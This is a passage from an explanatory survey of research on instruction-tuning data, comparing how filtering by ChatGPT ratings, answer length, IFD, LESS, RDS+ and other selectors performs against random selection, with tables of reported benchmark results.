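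The close link between layout and content can also make a model fragile. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), researchers barred an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters from using commas. Its average answer shrank from 685 tokens to 297 and contained 41% fewer distinct content words. The model could have given the same information in shorter sentences, but it switched to a different, much less detailed kind of answer. The researchers attribute this to instruction tuning, which they say had taught the model a narrow set of answer templates more than a general ability to be thorough.

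Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to limit "superficial" to the final layer. They argue that the original hypothesis left "knowledge" and "capabilities" so vague that supporters and critics were testing different claims. Their replacement is a measure of how much information somebody must add to a model $\theta$ to reach a score of $\delta$ on a task $T$:

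$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model, and its length in bits includes any prompt, training examples or new weights it contains. By this definition, the hypothesis holds if many tasks that would need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it.

The programs were very short. The pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. One of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs helped little more. The method uses the model itself to compress the stored prompts and examples, so text that the model already predicts well takes up little space.

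This definition removes much of the conflict with Raghavendra and colleagues. A few kilobytes can bring a model close to its best score, but the last few points take far more data, so whether fine-tuning looks superficial depends on the score one demands. The new version of the hypothesis also makes a weaker claim than "fine-tuning adds no ability". Pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached at most 58.4% on GSM8K, and that took a program of about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training, the model could reach 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues emphasise that post-training made strong performance much easier to get from the model, but it also raised the best score by 24 points. Some of that gain may come from GSM8K's training problems, which the developers had included in post-training. The program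 lengths are also upper bounds, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

### Do demonstrations have to be correct?

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) tested whether demonstrations need to be correct. The researchers took worked solutions from GSM8K and inserted the kinds of errors models make, such as multiplying instead of dividing. In a third of the corrupted datasets, they carried the wrong number through to the final answer. In another third they corrupted only the reasoning, and in the rest only the final answer. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the correct solutions solved 43.61% of the test problems within two attempts. When every demonstration contained an error, the average fell to 13.80%, so correct demonstrations do matter for a model that gets no further training.

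The researchers then continued training with reinforcement learning, in which the model tried each problem several times and was rewarded for correct final answers. Accuracy rose to about 60%, whether the demonstrations had been right or wrong. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations reached only 35.00%, partly because the model had never learned to lay out its answers properly. Adding eight three-line demonstrations with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised that to 69.30%. These cannot have taught the model arithmetic, but they showed it where to put its reasoning and final answer. Eight demonstrations with correct sums led to 60.93%. Training on false sums is unlikely to work better than training on correct ones, so the gap between these two runs may well be due to chance.

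Misra and colleagues suggest that developers could spend less effort on filtering out faulty reasoning, provided that the format is sound and later training checks the results. They tested only one small model on one set of school maths problems, each with a known answer. Rewarding correct answers made up for the errors in the demonstrations. Much of what people ask an assistant has no known correct answer, so the reward has to be based on people's preferences. Gudibande and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred confident answers that were wrong, so a reward based on judgements like theirs could reinforce mistakes instead of removing them.

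## Why do two filters of the same dataset keep different examples?

Developers can discard faulty demonstrations instead of correcting them. Two research groups did this with Alpaca's 52,002 examples, in 2023 and 2024. One kept the answers that ChatGPT rated most accurate, and the other kept the longest answers. The two selections had little in common, yet each group reported that training on its small subset produced a better model than training on the whole dataset.

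### Rating every answer

In *ALPAGASUS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted a carefully chosen dataset like LIMA's without paying people to choose it. They showed ChatGPT each Alpaca example and asked it to rate the accuracy of the answer from 0 to 5, then explain the score. They did not define accuracy in the prompt or describe what a 3 or a 4 should look like. After looking at the distribution of scores, they kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, or 17.7% of the dataset.

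One example was a true-or-false question about whether the capital of France is London. The answer, "False. The capital of France is Paris", got a 5. Another was an instruction to classify a banana as animal or vegetable, and text-davinci-003 had written "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." ChatGPT misread this clumsy answer and gave it a 2, explaining that the answer classified the banana as an animal.

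ChatGPT's scores partly measured detail, although the prompt specified only accuracy. Many of the discarded examples had no obvious error. A comparison of commercial and investment banks scored 4, and ChatGPT's explanation described it as "mostly accurate" and recommended more detail and more specific examples, but identified no mistake. Chen and colleagues also filtered Dolly, a dataset written by employees of the software company Databricks. A one-line definition of a bicameral legislature in that dataset scored 4 because, according to ChatGPT's explanation, it was accurate but could have included more information.

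About 30,000 examples, more than half of the dataset, scored 4. The stricter filter discarded these and about 13,000 with lower scores. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 4, about 39,000 examples passed. Discarding only the 13,000 lower-scoring examples had little effect, and the resulting model did better than Alpaca on two of four test sets and showed no advantage on the other two. Most of the stricter filter's improvement came from also discarding the 30,000 examples that ChatGPT had considered fairly good.

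### Results against the full set and a random one

Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the 9,229 examples, using the same settings as Alpaca, and called them AlpaGasus. They had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with Alpaca's on 730 instructions from the four test sets, and gave it each pair in both orders because LLM judges often favour an answer for its position. GPT-4 preferred AlpaGasus on every test set and at both sizes. It also preferred AlpaGasus to models trained on 9,229 randomly chosen examples, so the improvement did not come simply from using less data.

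Three people then compared the 13-billion-parameter AlpaGasus with the Alpaca model of the same size on 160 instructions. By majority vote, AlpaGasus had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. Excluding ties, it won 66% of the time, which would rarely happen by chance. This is evidence that AlpaGasus was better than Alpaca, but the votes can't show whether ChatGPT's ratings made it better, because the three people did not see answers from the model trained on random examples. The evidence for that comes from GPT-4 and automatic tests.

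The 7-billion-parameter models scored as follows on the automatic tests, in per cent:

| Test | All 52,002 | Filtered 9,229 | Random 9,229 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 40.86 | 38.78 | 36.93 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 33.01 | 33.76 | 31.89 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 25.87 | 26.03 | 25.88 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 11.69 | 12.20 | 11.59 |

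Three of the four scores were slightly higher than with the full dataset. HumanEval has 164 problems, so its gain is less than one more solved problem. The largest change was a fall on MMLU, where the 13-billion-parameter model's score also fell, from 47.89 to 46.12. The results from random selection help explain the fall. Training the smaller model on a random 9,229 examples instead of all 52,002 lowered its MMLU score by 3.93 points. Choosing the examples by rating recovered 1.85 of those points, so the ratings helped but did not fully make up for the lost data.

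### What the filter removed unasked

GPT-4's preference for AlpaGasus did not extend to every kind of task. On one test set, which sorts its instructions into 29 skills, the 7-billion-parameter AlpaGasus matched or beat Alpaca on 22 but had no advantage on the other seven, which included writing code. Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. They counted the examples that mentioned Python, Java, C++ or C#, and found 718 in Alpaca but only 85 in the filtered set. At the average retention rate, about 127 would have survived:

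$$718 \times \frac{9{,}229}{52{,}002} \approx 127$$

A gap of 42 is about four times the variation expected by chance. ChatGPT may have been right to give these examples lower scores, since text-davinci-003 could well have made more mistakes in code than in general advice. But nobody had decided that the model should see less code. Scoring examples one at a time does not measure the mix that remains, so the developer has to check that mix separately.

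Filters for other kinds of data have had similar side effects. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examined methods that select worked solutions by the probability a model assigns to the text. The selected solutions averaged about 9,800 tokens, and the rejected ones about 15,400. The paper attributes this bias to the length of the individual reasoning steps. Overall length doesn't explain it, because longer solutions tended to be more probable.

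### Keeping the longest answers

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected examples without a grader by keeping the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers, the same number as in LIMA. They reasoned that a long answer usually has more information for a model to learn from and is harder to memorise. For comparison, they took the 1,000 examples with the highest AlpaGasus ratings. They trained Llama 2 7B on each set and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 1,030 instructions.

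The model trained on the longest answers won 46.3% of comparisons with the LIMA-trained model, lost 28.3%, and tied the rest. Against the model trained on the highest-rated answers, it won 67.7% and lost 15.8%. Against full Alpaca, it won 72.4% and lost 15.2%. Google's PaLM 2 ranked the models the same way.

By ChatGPT's ratings, the winning data was worse than average in one respect and better in another. Of the 1,000 longest examples, 537 had scored 3.5, but the paper's chart of scores appears to put another 277 at 4.5, high enough to pass the AlpaGasus filter. Combining these figures with those from *ALPAGASUS* gives this comparison:

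| | All of Alpaca | Highest-rated 1,000 | Longest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored below 4, per 1,000 examples | about 250 | 0 | 545 |
| Scored 4, per 1,000 | about 570 | 0 | 178 |
| Scored 4.5 or 5, per 1,000 | 177 | 1,000 | 277 |
| Average answer in the training data, in tokens | 51 | 64 | 257 |
| Average answer from the trained model, in tokens | 86 | 100 | 225 |

Long answers were more likely than others to score below 4, perhaps because they have more room for mistakes. They were also more likely to reach 4.5, which fits the grader's tendency to give detailed answers higher scores.

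Zhao and colleagues report that the 1,000 highest-rated examples and the 1,000 longest barely overlap. Ties in the ratings explain much of this. Only 11 of the highest-rated 1,000 scored 5, so nearly all of the 9,229 examples that passed the AlpaGasus filter must have scored exactly 4.5. The other 989 places had to be filled from these tied examples, and the ratings could not determine which to include. The full 9,229 include 277 of the longest 1,000, compared with 177 expected for a random 1,000, but an arbitrary choice of 989 would have included only about 30 of those 277. Length and rated accuracy are therefore only weakly related in this dataset, and selecting by one gives a mostly different set from selecting by the other.

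### Why long answers might train better

The longest thousand answers provide about 257,000 tokens to learn from, and the highest-rated thousand about 64,000. The amount of text cannot fully explain why the longest thousand did better, because full Alpaca provides about 2.7 million tokens and did worse than both. Full Alpaca still provides more text after counting repetition, since the researchers went through the thousand longest examples fifteen times and full Alpaca three times. The typical length of the answers seems to matter as well as the total amount of text, because models copy that length, as the Alpaca model did.

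Necula and colleagues think their finding about relatively long answers supports the result of Zhao and colleagues, because all their training sets had the same total number of tokens. But those totals include the prompts, so the sets with relatively long answers still had more answer tokens to learn from.

The advantage also depends on the dataset. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 examples made by having ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's instructions into more complex ones and answer them. The longest thousand beat the highest-rated thousand by only 38.3% to 35.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that Evol-Instruct is better data to begin with, so even a grader's choices are good enough. Another possible explanation is that its answers are already long, averaging 265 tokens, slightly more than Alpaca's longest thousand.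 If so, selecting by length helped on Alpaca mainly because most of its answers are short.

*Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) found a similar pattern. Selecting examples with long answers beat selecting for quality or diversity in every comparison, and the narrowest win was over high-quality examples from Evol-Instruct, the dataset behind WizardLM.

### Did the judges simply prefer longer answers?

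Because of length bias, a model that has learned to write long answers may win without being more useful. Zhao and colleagues ran several checks and considered the results "conclusive evidence" that length bias did not explain their findings. Some of these checks are much stronger than others.

LIMA's training answers were twice as long as those in the longest thousand, but the Llama 2 7B models trained on the two sets wrote answers of similar length, averaging 212 tokens for LIMA and 225 for the longest thousand. With Mistral 7B as the base model, the LIMA model wrote longer answers and still lost by 44.2% to 33.9%, so length cannot account for that result. On Llama 2 13B, however, LIMA won by 44.3% to 36.2%, so choosing the longest examples did not reliably beat a dataset that people had chosen with care.

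A second check raised the maximum length of an answer from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. This made the best model's answers 38% longer on average, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard where an LLM judge compares models with GPT-4 Turbo, fell from 7.88% to 7.83%. This is weak evidence about length bias, because a higher limit can only lengthen answers that had already reached 2,048 tokens, and there is no reason to expect a judge to reward those for being even longer. The length difference that needs explaining is much smaller, between answers of about 100 tokens and answers of about 225.

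Two further experiments dealt with that difference directly. In the first, the researchers prevented the Llama 2 models from ending an answer before the 150th token. In the second, they used prompts with Mistral 7B, asking the model trained on highly rated data for a set number of paragraphs and the other to "answer in as few words as possible". GPT-4's verdicts on the longest thousand against the highest-rated thousand were:

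| Base model and control | Average lengths, in tokens | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 225 and 100 | 67.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, no early ending | 202 and 153 | 57.0% | 20.0% | 23.0% |
| Mistral 7B, none | 184 and 106 | 67.4% | 18.1% | 14.5% |
| Mistral 7B, length set by prompt | 158 and 143 | 45.4% | 22.6% | 32.0% |

The first control left a gap of 49 tokens. It was also unfair to the model with shorter answers, which had to keep writing after it had finished. If a model answers a question properly in 80 tokens, forcing it to produce 70 more is likely to make the answer worse.

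The prompts brought the lengths much closer together. GPT-4's margin between wins and losses shrank by about three-quarters, from 52.9 points to 13.4, and PaLM 2's shrank from 60.3 to 18.9. The remaining margin is still too large to be chance over a thousand instructions, so training on the longest answers probably did teach the model something besides length. Some of the lost margin may also have been a real benefit, because telling a model to be as brief as possible removes useful explanation along with padding.

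### What people and factual tests found

Zhao and colleagues also collected 425 human judgements on 100 instructions. People preferred the longest-answer model to full Alpaca 71.0% of the time, although the researchers had told them not to choose an answer for its length. That instruction helps, but people can follow it and still find the longer answer more helpful because it covers more. Full Alpaca was also the weakest opponent in GPT-4's comparisons. The study confirms that people preferred the longest-answer model to Alpaca, but it provides no evidence that they would have preferred it to a model trained on the highest-rated answers.

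Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of length. The researchers averaged four of them, covering science questions, exam subjects, common misconceptions and common-sense reasoning. Llama 2 7B scored 53.1% before instruction tuning, 53.3% after training on full Alpaca, 54.1% on the longest thousand, 54.4% on the highest-rated thousand and 55.9% on LIMA. The two Alpaca selections scored almost the same, even though GPT-4 had preferred one of them by more than four to one, so that preference had little to do with greater knowledge. GPT-4 may still have been right, because multiple-choice tests don't measure how well a model explains or organises an answer.

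One sample task in the paper is to plan a five-day trip to Switzerland. The model trained on the longest answers wrote a detailed plan with museums, cable cars and boat trips, but it recommended a "famous Meierihne cheese" that does not exist. LIMA's plan listed the same restaurant several times for one day. The first plan is easier to read and probably more helpful, but a traveller would have to check it.

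### How far rating and usefulness agree

GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest answers, although ChatGPT had scored more than half of those answers below 4 for accuracy. The two graders disagreed partly because they were given different criteria. Both groups used the same judging prompt, which asked GPT-4 to rate "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details", while ChatGPT had rated the training data for accuracy alone. It is not surprising that data chosen for accuracy did worse on a test that also rewarded detail. When Chen and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a prompt that told GPT-4 to ignore length, AlpaGasus stayed ahead of Alpaca, but that comparison involved a much smaller difference in length.

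Ratings matched usefulness better when the training answers stayed about the same length. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo, the version of ChatGPT that had supplied the ratings, criticise and improve each of the thousand longest answers. The average length fell slightly, from 257 to 244 tokens, while the number of examples scoring 4.5 or 5 apparently rose from 277 to 526. The model trained on the new answers beat LIMA by 61.0% to 19.7%. Its average on the multiple-choice tests, which don't depend on a judge, rose from 54.1% to 56.4%, mostly because it did better on the questions about common misconceptions. Rewriting changed the answers' layout and style as well as their accuracy, so it is unclear which change helped.

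The longest-answers rule takes almost no computation, and later researchers have used it as a baseline for more complicated methods. *T-SHIRT* (2025) compares its method with this rule on Alpaca-GPT4. GPT-4 has also remained a common judge. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) used it to compare models trained on between 1% and 25% of Alpaca with the original model. *ALPAGASUS* and *Long Is More for Alignment* also relied mainly on LLM judges. Their human evaluators compared the resulting models only with a model trained on all of Alpaca, so neither study asked people to choose between a model trained on the highest-rated answers and one trained on the longest.

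## Do quality scores choose better data than chance?

A quality score is worth computing only if the examples selected with it train a better model than the same number of examples drawn at random. ChatGPT's ratings met that standard on Alpaca, a pool of 52,000 examples from a single source. But developers of large assistants choose from millions of examples from many sources. In pools like that, most of the published scores researchers have tested did no better than random selection, and some did clearly worse.

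### What the scores measure

*Instruction-following difficulty* (IFD) compares how well a model predicts an answer $A$ with and without the instruction $Q$. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, define it as the ratio of two average losses over the answer's $N$ tokens:

$$\text{IFD}(Q,A) = \frac{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(a_i \mid Q, a_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(a_i \mid a_{<i})}$$

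Suppose the French translation of a sentence has an average loss of 4.0 on its own and 1.0 after the instruction. Its IFD is the ratio of the two, 0.25, which is low because the instruction almost determines the answer. A poem's loss might fall only from 3.0 to 2.7, for an IFD of 0.9. The method keeps the examples with the highest scores, on the theory that a model has most to learn where the instruction least helps it predict the answer. But an answer unrelated to its instruction will also score close to 1.

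Other researchers divide perplexities, the exponentials of these losses, which can change the ranking. An answer whose loss falls from 4.0 to 3.2 has a loss ratio of 0.80 and a perplexity ratio of $e^{-0.8}$, or 0.45. An answer whose loss falls from 1.0 to 0.7 has ratios of 0.70 and 0.74, so the first answer ranks higher by loss ratio but lower by perplexity ratio. Two studies can therefore both report results for "IFD" and select different examples.

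DEITA selects for complex instructions, good answers and variety across the set. Its developers had ChatGPT revise examples in steps to make them more complex or better, and then grade them. Han and Huang (2026) explain in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* that two smaller models then learned to do the grading. The complexity grader assigns a probability to each whole number from 1 to 6, and the score is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. If it gives 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the score is 4.2. A final rule limits how similar the chosen examples may be. Apart from that rule, "good" here means rated highly by ChatGPT's standards.

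LESS defines "good" by a target task. Someone supplies a set $V$ of examples of that task, and the method estimates whether training on a candidate $x$ would improve the model on them:

$$\text{Inf}(x,V) = \sum_i \eta_i \cos\big(\nabla\ell(V;\theta_i),\, \Gamma(x;\theta_i)\big)$$

The $\theta_i$ are versions of the model saved during a short trial run, and the $\eta_i$ are the learning rates at those points. The gradient $\nabla\ell(V;\theta_i)$ describes how the loss on the target examples changes with the model's weights, and $\Gamma$ is the candidate's gradient, adjusted for the training algorithm. If the two point in similar directions, a training step on the candidate should also lower the loss on the target. This measures training utility almost directly, but only for the chosen target.

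RDS+ also needs a target but doesn't use gradients. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) run every candidate through the model they plan to train and average the model's final internal states into one list of numbers per candidate. They do the same with tens or hundreds of sample questions and answers from the target task. They then cycle through the samples, adding the most similar candidate not yet chosen for each one, until the set is full. Under RDS+, a good example is one that the model represents similarly to samples from the target task.

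### Six methods against five random draws

Xia and colleagues used two large pools. OpenHermes-2.5 has about a million examples from 16 sources, and WildChat provided 440,000 English conversations between real users and ChatGPT. They left out AlpaGasus and DEITA because having a stronger model grade so many examples would have cost too much, and instead tested methods in which the model does its own scoring.

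Besides IFD and LESS, they tested four other selection methods. SelectIT has the model rate each example from 1 to 5 under several wordings of the prompt and favours examples whose ratings are high and stable. Cross-entropy selection picks the examples whose answers have the highest total loss. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the examples least like those already selected, and ZIP looks for a set that compresses poorly, a sign that it contains little repetition.

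Each method chose 10,000 examples, and the researchers also drew five random sets of that size. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on every set and averaged scores for reasoning, maths, code, exam knowledge and instruction following:

| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mean of five | 58.11 | 53.00 | 59.16 | 53.35 |
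| Random, lowest and highest | 57.04–59.26 | 51.64–54.01 | 58.52–59.55 | 52.79–54.35 |
| LESS | 55.50 | 50.79 | 53.81 | 53.52 |
| IFD | 55.13 | 48.69 | 57.43 | 53.08 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 51.79 | 58.72 | 51.15 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.02 | 47.59 | 60.39 | 54.10 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.58 | 53.45 | 59.70 | 52.06 |
| ZIP | 58.76 | 52.89 | 60.50 | 54.59 |
| All data | 59.73 | 57.17 | 61.65 | 54.58 |

If a method's choice were no different from another random draw, it would have a one in six chance of beating all five random sets and the same chance of falling below all five. We would then expect about four of the 24 results to beat all the random sets and about four to fall below them all. Five results beat them all, about as many as expected, but ten fell below them all, more than twice as many as expected.

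Xia and colleagues also ran significance tests and found no advantage for any method. Those tests add little, because they appear to pool raw scores from tasks as different as school maths and strict formatting. The scores vary so much between tasks that a gain of one or two points would be undetectable.

The researchers concluded that diversity matters more than quality. To test this, they grouped the OpenHermes examples by topic and took the highest-scoring examples within each group instead of the highest-scoring overall. This raised the average in six of eight cases, and cross-entropy selection with Llama 3 gained almost five points. But none of the eight new sets beat the average random set. Grouping restored some of the variety lost by selecting on scores, and a random draw preserves that variety without any scoring.

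One simple rule, choosing examples by length within each group, did better with Llama 3. It averaged 56.23 on OpenHermes and 55.51 on WildChat, above every random set. With Qwen2, its averages fell within the range of the random sets. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models gain most from long texts.

### Choosing from 5.8 million examples

Ivison and colleagues returned to the data sources of Tülu 2, an open assistant, and kept all 5.8 million examples that its developers had considered. They trained Llama 2 7B on the examples each method selected and averaged the scores on seven tests. In the first two columns of this table, each method chose a separate set of 10,000 examples for each test. In the last column, each method chose one set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests.

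| Selection | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, equal shares per source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too costly | too costly |
| Similarity, NV-Embed model | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
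| Similarity, GTR model | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Tülu 2's own mixture | – | – | 49.5 |

RDS+ had the highest average in every column and beat the mixture that Tülu 2's developers put together by hand. The researchers also tested sets of different sizes, up to 2.5 million examples, and RDS+ beat random selection at every size. Training on the 326,000 examples it selected, about 6% of the pool, matched training on the whole pool, and training on more than a million did better.

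When RDS+ selected 10,000 examples from the full pool, about four-fifths of its lead over plain random selection came from two of the seven benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, which relies on an LLM judge, RDS+ scored 53.5 and random selection 15.1. On the maths problems in GSM8K, the scores were 33.9 and 17.4. On MMLU's exam questions, RDS+ scored 0.6 points higher.

RDS+ also used information that random selection doesn't, because its sample questions came from the same distribution as the tests. To check how much this mattered, Ivison and colleagues replaced the sample questions with ones from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. On the Tülu 2 pool, the average fell only from 50.9 to 50.4. They then selected 939,000 examples from the larger collection behind Tülu 3 and trained Llama 3.1 8B. With sample questions matched to the tests, RDS+ scored 76.1, against 74.6 for random selection.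 With Arena Hard questions, it scored only 67.3. Its AlpacaEval score rose to 84.5, but its score on a test of questions in many languages fell to 49.4, more than 20 points below random selection. RDS+ is therefore good at finding data for a known purpose, but a developer who doesn't know what users will ask has less reason to expect a gain.

### Long answers to short prompts

Necula and colleagues did 48 training runs on low, middle and high thirds of the data and found that the *response ratio*, an answer's length divided by its prompt's, best predicted utility. They also tested an example's total length, the rarity of the words in its answer, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer, which they call alignment.

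The ratio partly sorts examples by kind of task. In FLAN, one of the datasets, the examples with the highest ratios had a median prompt length of 44 tokens and a median answer length of 24.5. For the rest, the medians were 113.5 and 3. In one high-ratio example, the prompt is a request for a positive restaurant-site review and the answer is a full review. In a low-ratio example, the prompt contains a long review and a question about its sentiment, and the answer is one word, "positive".

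Alignment also looked like a good predictor, but only in the other dataset, Natural Instructions. In FLAN, the middle third by alignment trained the best models. Necula and colleagues found that 49% of FLAN's highest-ratio examples were in that middle third, while about the same share of Natural Instructions' highest-ratio examples were in the top third. Perhaps alignment seemed useful only where it happened to pick out examples with high ratios.

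They tested this with a *cross-ablation* of 24 more runs. They removed the third of the data with the highest response ratios, sorted the rest by alignment, and trained on the new thirds. On FLAN, the middle third lost its advantage. They then removed the most aligned third instead and sorted the rest by ratio. The results hardly changed, and they concluded that the ratio was the main cause.

The first half of that experiment is convincing, but the second half is weaker. Only 20% of FLAN's highest-ratio examples were in the most aligned third, so removing that third left the other 80% in place. Little change was likely whether or not alignment mattered.

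All 72 runs used a single random seed, and none trained on a random set for comparison. The study shows which third of the data lowered perplexity most, but not how far that third would beat a random sample with the same number of tokens. Necula and colleagues advise against using any one metric as a universal filter, since this one would undervalue short answers that are correct and useful.

### Are difficult examples useful?

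IFD is based on the assumption that difficult examples teach the most. Han and Huang tested a related idea by placing an example in a model's prompt as a demonstration and measuring how much it lowered the IFD of five similar examples. If their average IFD fell from 0.80 to 0.65, the example's influence would be 0.15. This method measures how much an example helps with other tasks, and it requires no training.

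In their results, difficult examples were somewhat more influential overall, with rank correlations of 0.39 on Alpaca-GPT4 and 0.26 on WizardLM. Yet they write in their abstract that difficulty "negatively correlates" with this influence, which would contradict the premise of IFD. Picking the very hardest examples was still a poor way to find the most influential ones. The hardest tenth and the most influential tenth shared 10.1% of their members on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14.4% on WizardLM, when two random tenths would share 10%.

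Difficulty still worked well as a filter in the same study. GPT-4.1-mini compared Llama 3.1 8B trained on the hardest 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 with the same model trained on all of it, and the model trained on less data won by a net 19.8% of comparisons. Han and Huang's own method, which adds a rule for variety, won by 21.5%. On WizardLM, difficulty did slightly better than their method. These comparisons had no random baseline, so they show that a tenth of the data was enough to score well with the judge, but not that the choice of tenth mattered.

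Han and Huang included a random baseline in a medical experiment, where each method chose 30% of a set of health questions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.3 on three medical exams after training on their selection, 35.8 after training on a random selection and 52.0 after training on all the data. The 14.5-point advantage over random selection is impressive, but it is odd that a random 30% fell 16 points behind the full set. Repeating the experiment with several random draws would show whether this one was unlucky.

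### New selectors

Some papers report that new methods clearly beat random selection. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model answers each instruction five times, and the instruction scores high if the answers differ from one another in several ways. The method then takes the highest scorers from each of 1,000 groups of similar instructions. Li and colleagues chose 10,000 examples from each of three pools of 52,000 to 100,000 and trained two models, with five seeds per result. Their method beat random selection in all six combinations of pool and model, by 2.3 to 6.5 points.

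Five seeds make this better evidence than most, but the gain depended heavily on the number of groups. On Alpaca-GPT4 with Llama 3, random selection scored 46.06 and the method scored 50.85 with 1,000 groups. With 200, 500 and 2,000 groups, the method scored 45.23, 46.23 and 45.91. There is no obvious reason why 1,000 groups should work so much better than 500 or 2,000, and a developer with a new dataset would not know which number to use.

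Both models had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment. Qwen2.5 did worse after training on each full pool than after training on a random 10,000 examples from it, which suggests that the extra training was damaging skills it already had. A good selector may have helped here partly by limiting that damage.

*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSelection, a program that searches for the best sequence of filters instead of one best score. It trains a model on the data a sequence selects, then uses the model's test scores to choose the next sequence, trying up to fifteen. On a mixed pool of 90,000 examples, the best sequence beat a random selection by 0.9, 2.8 and 4.1 points on three small models.

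Those scores came from the same four tests used to guide the search, which favours the data it chose. On two tests of reasoning about networks that the search had not used, the chosen data still beat the random selection on all three models, by an average of about three points. It did not always beat the full pool or the best of a set of randomly assembled filter sequences.

### Rewriting poor examples

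In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues tried to recover what was useful in the poor examples that selection discards as worthless. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate about 300,000 examples from five datasets for rarity, complexity and informativeness, then adjusted ratings that seemed inconsistent with those of similar examples. This left 123,786 usable examples rated 0 to 2 out of 5.

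GPT-4o-mini then merged related examples into new ones. It checked each result for missing information, an unclear question or an indirect answer, and revised it when a check failed. The process produced 54,888 examples. Average scores on five tests were:

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All examples rated 0–2 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Random selection from those | 48.3 | 54.7 |
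| Low-rated examples rewritten one at a time | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Low-rated examples merged, checked and revised | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| All examples rated 3–5 | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| The whole pool | 48.7 | 56.8 |

The ratings distinguished better data from worse, since the 131,247 examples rated 3 to 5 trained better models than a similar number rated 0 to 2. The repaired data did even better, but with Llama it beat the whole pool by only 0.6 points. Rewriting examples one at a time did worse than randomly selecting unedited ones.

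Yang and colleagues also read 30 of the new examples. Only 18 had answers that were consistent and faithful to the sources, and 14 passed all five checks. So data with many faults trained better models than data that GPT-4o-mini had rated highly. The researchers acknowledge that merging may have changed the mix of tasks and subjects, and that they can't attribute the gain to better examples alone.

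### Why the results differ

IFD appears in enough of these studies to show what changes from one to the next. The scores below are comparable only within a row, because the models and tests differ:

| Pool | Examples | IFD | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 52,000 | 48.92 | 46.06 |
| WizardLM | 70,000 | 50.19 | 48.03 |
| Wu and colleagues' mixture | 90,000 | 14.96 | 18.83 |
| Low-rated examples from five datasets | 124,000 | 49.8 | 54.7 |
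| Tülu 2 sources, sample | 200,000 | 38.7 | 40.9 |
| WildChat | 440,000 | 53.08 | 53.35 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 1 million | 48.69 | 53.00 |
| Tülu 2 sources, all | 5.8 million | 35.8 | 40.7 |

IFD beat random selection on the two small pools made by a single method. It lost on every mixture, including one barely larger than WizardLM, and nearly tied on WildChat, which is large but comes from one chat service. The variety of the pool therefore seems to matter more than its size, probably because a score applied to mixed data ranks kinds of task as much as individual examples. If poems score higher than translations, poems will fill the top of the ranking, however good the translations are. In OpenHermes, IFD selected very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens.

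Quality scores can choose worse data when the pool is larger. Choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 means taking the top 5%, but from 5.8 million it means taking the top 0.2%. Any flaw in the score then has much more influence on which examples are chosen, as in over-optimisation. Four of the scores that Ivison and colleagues tested, including IFD, did worse with the larger pool.

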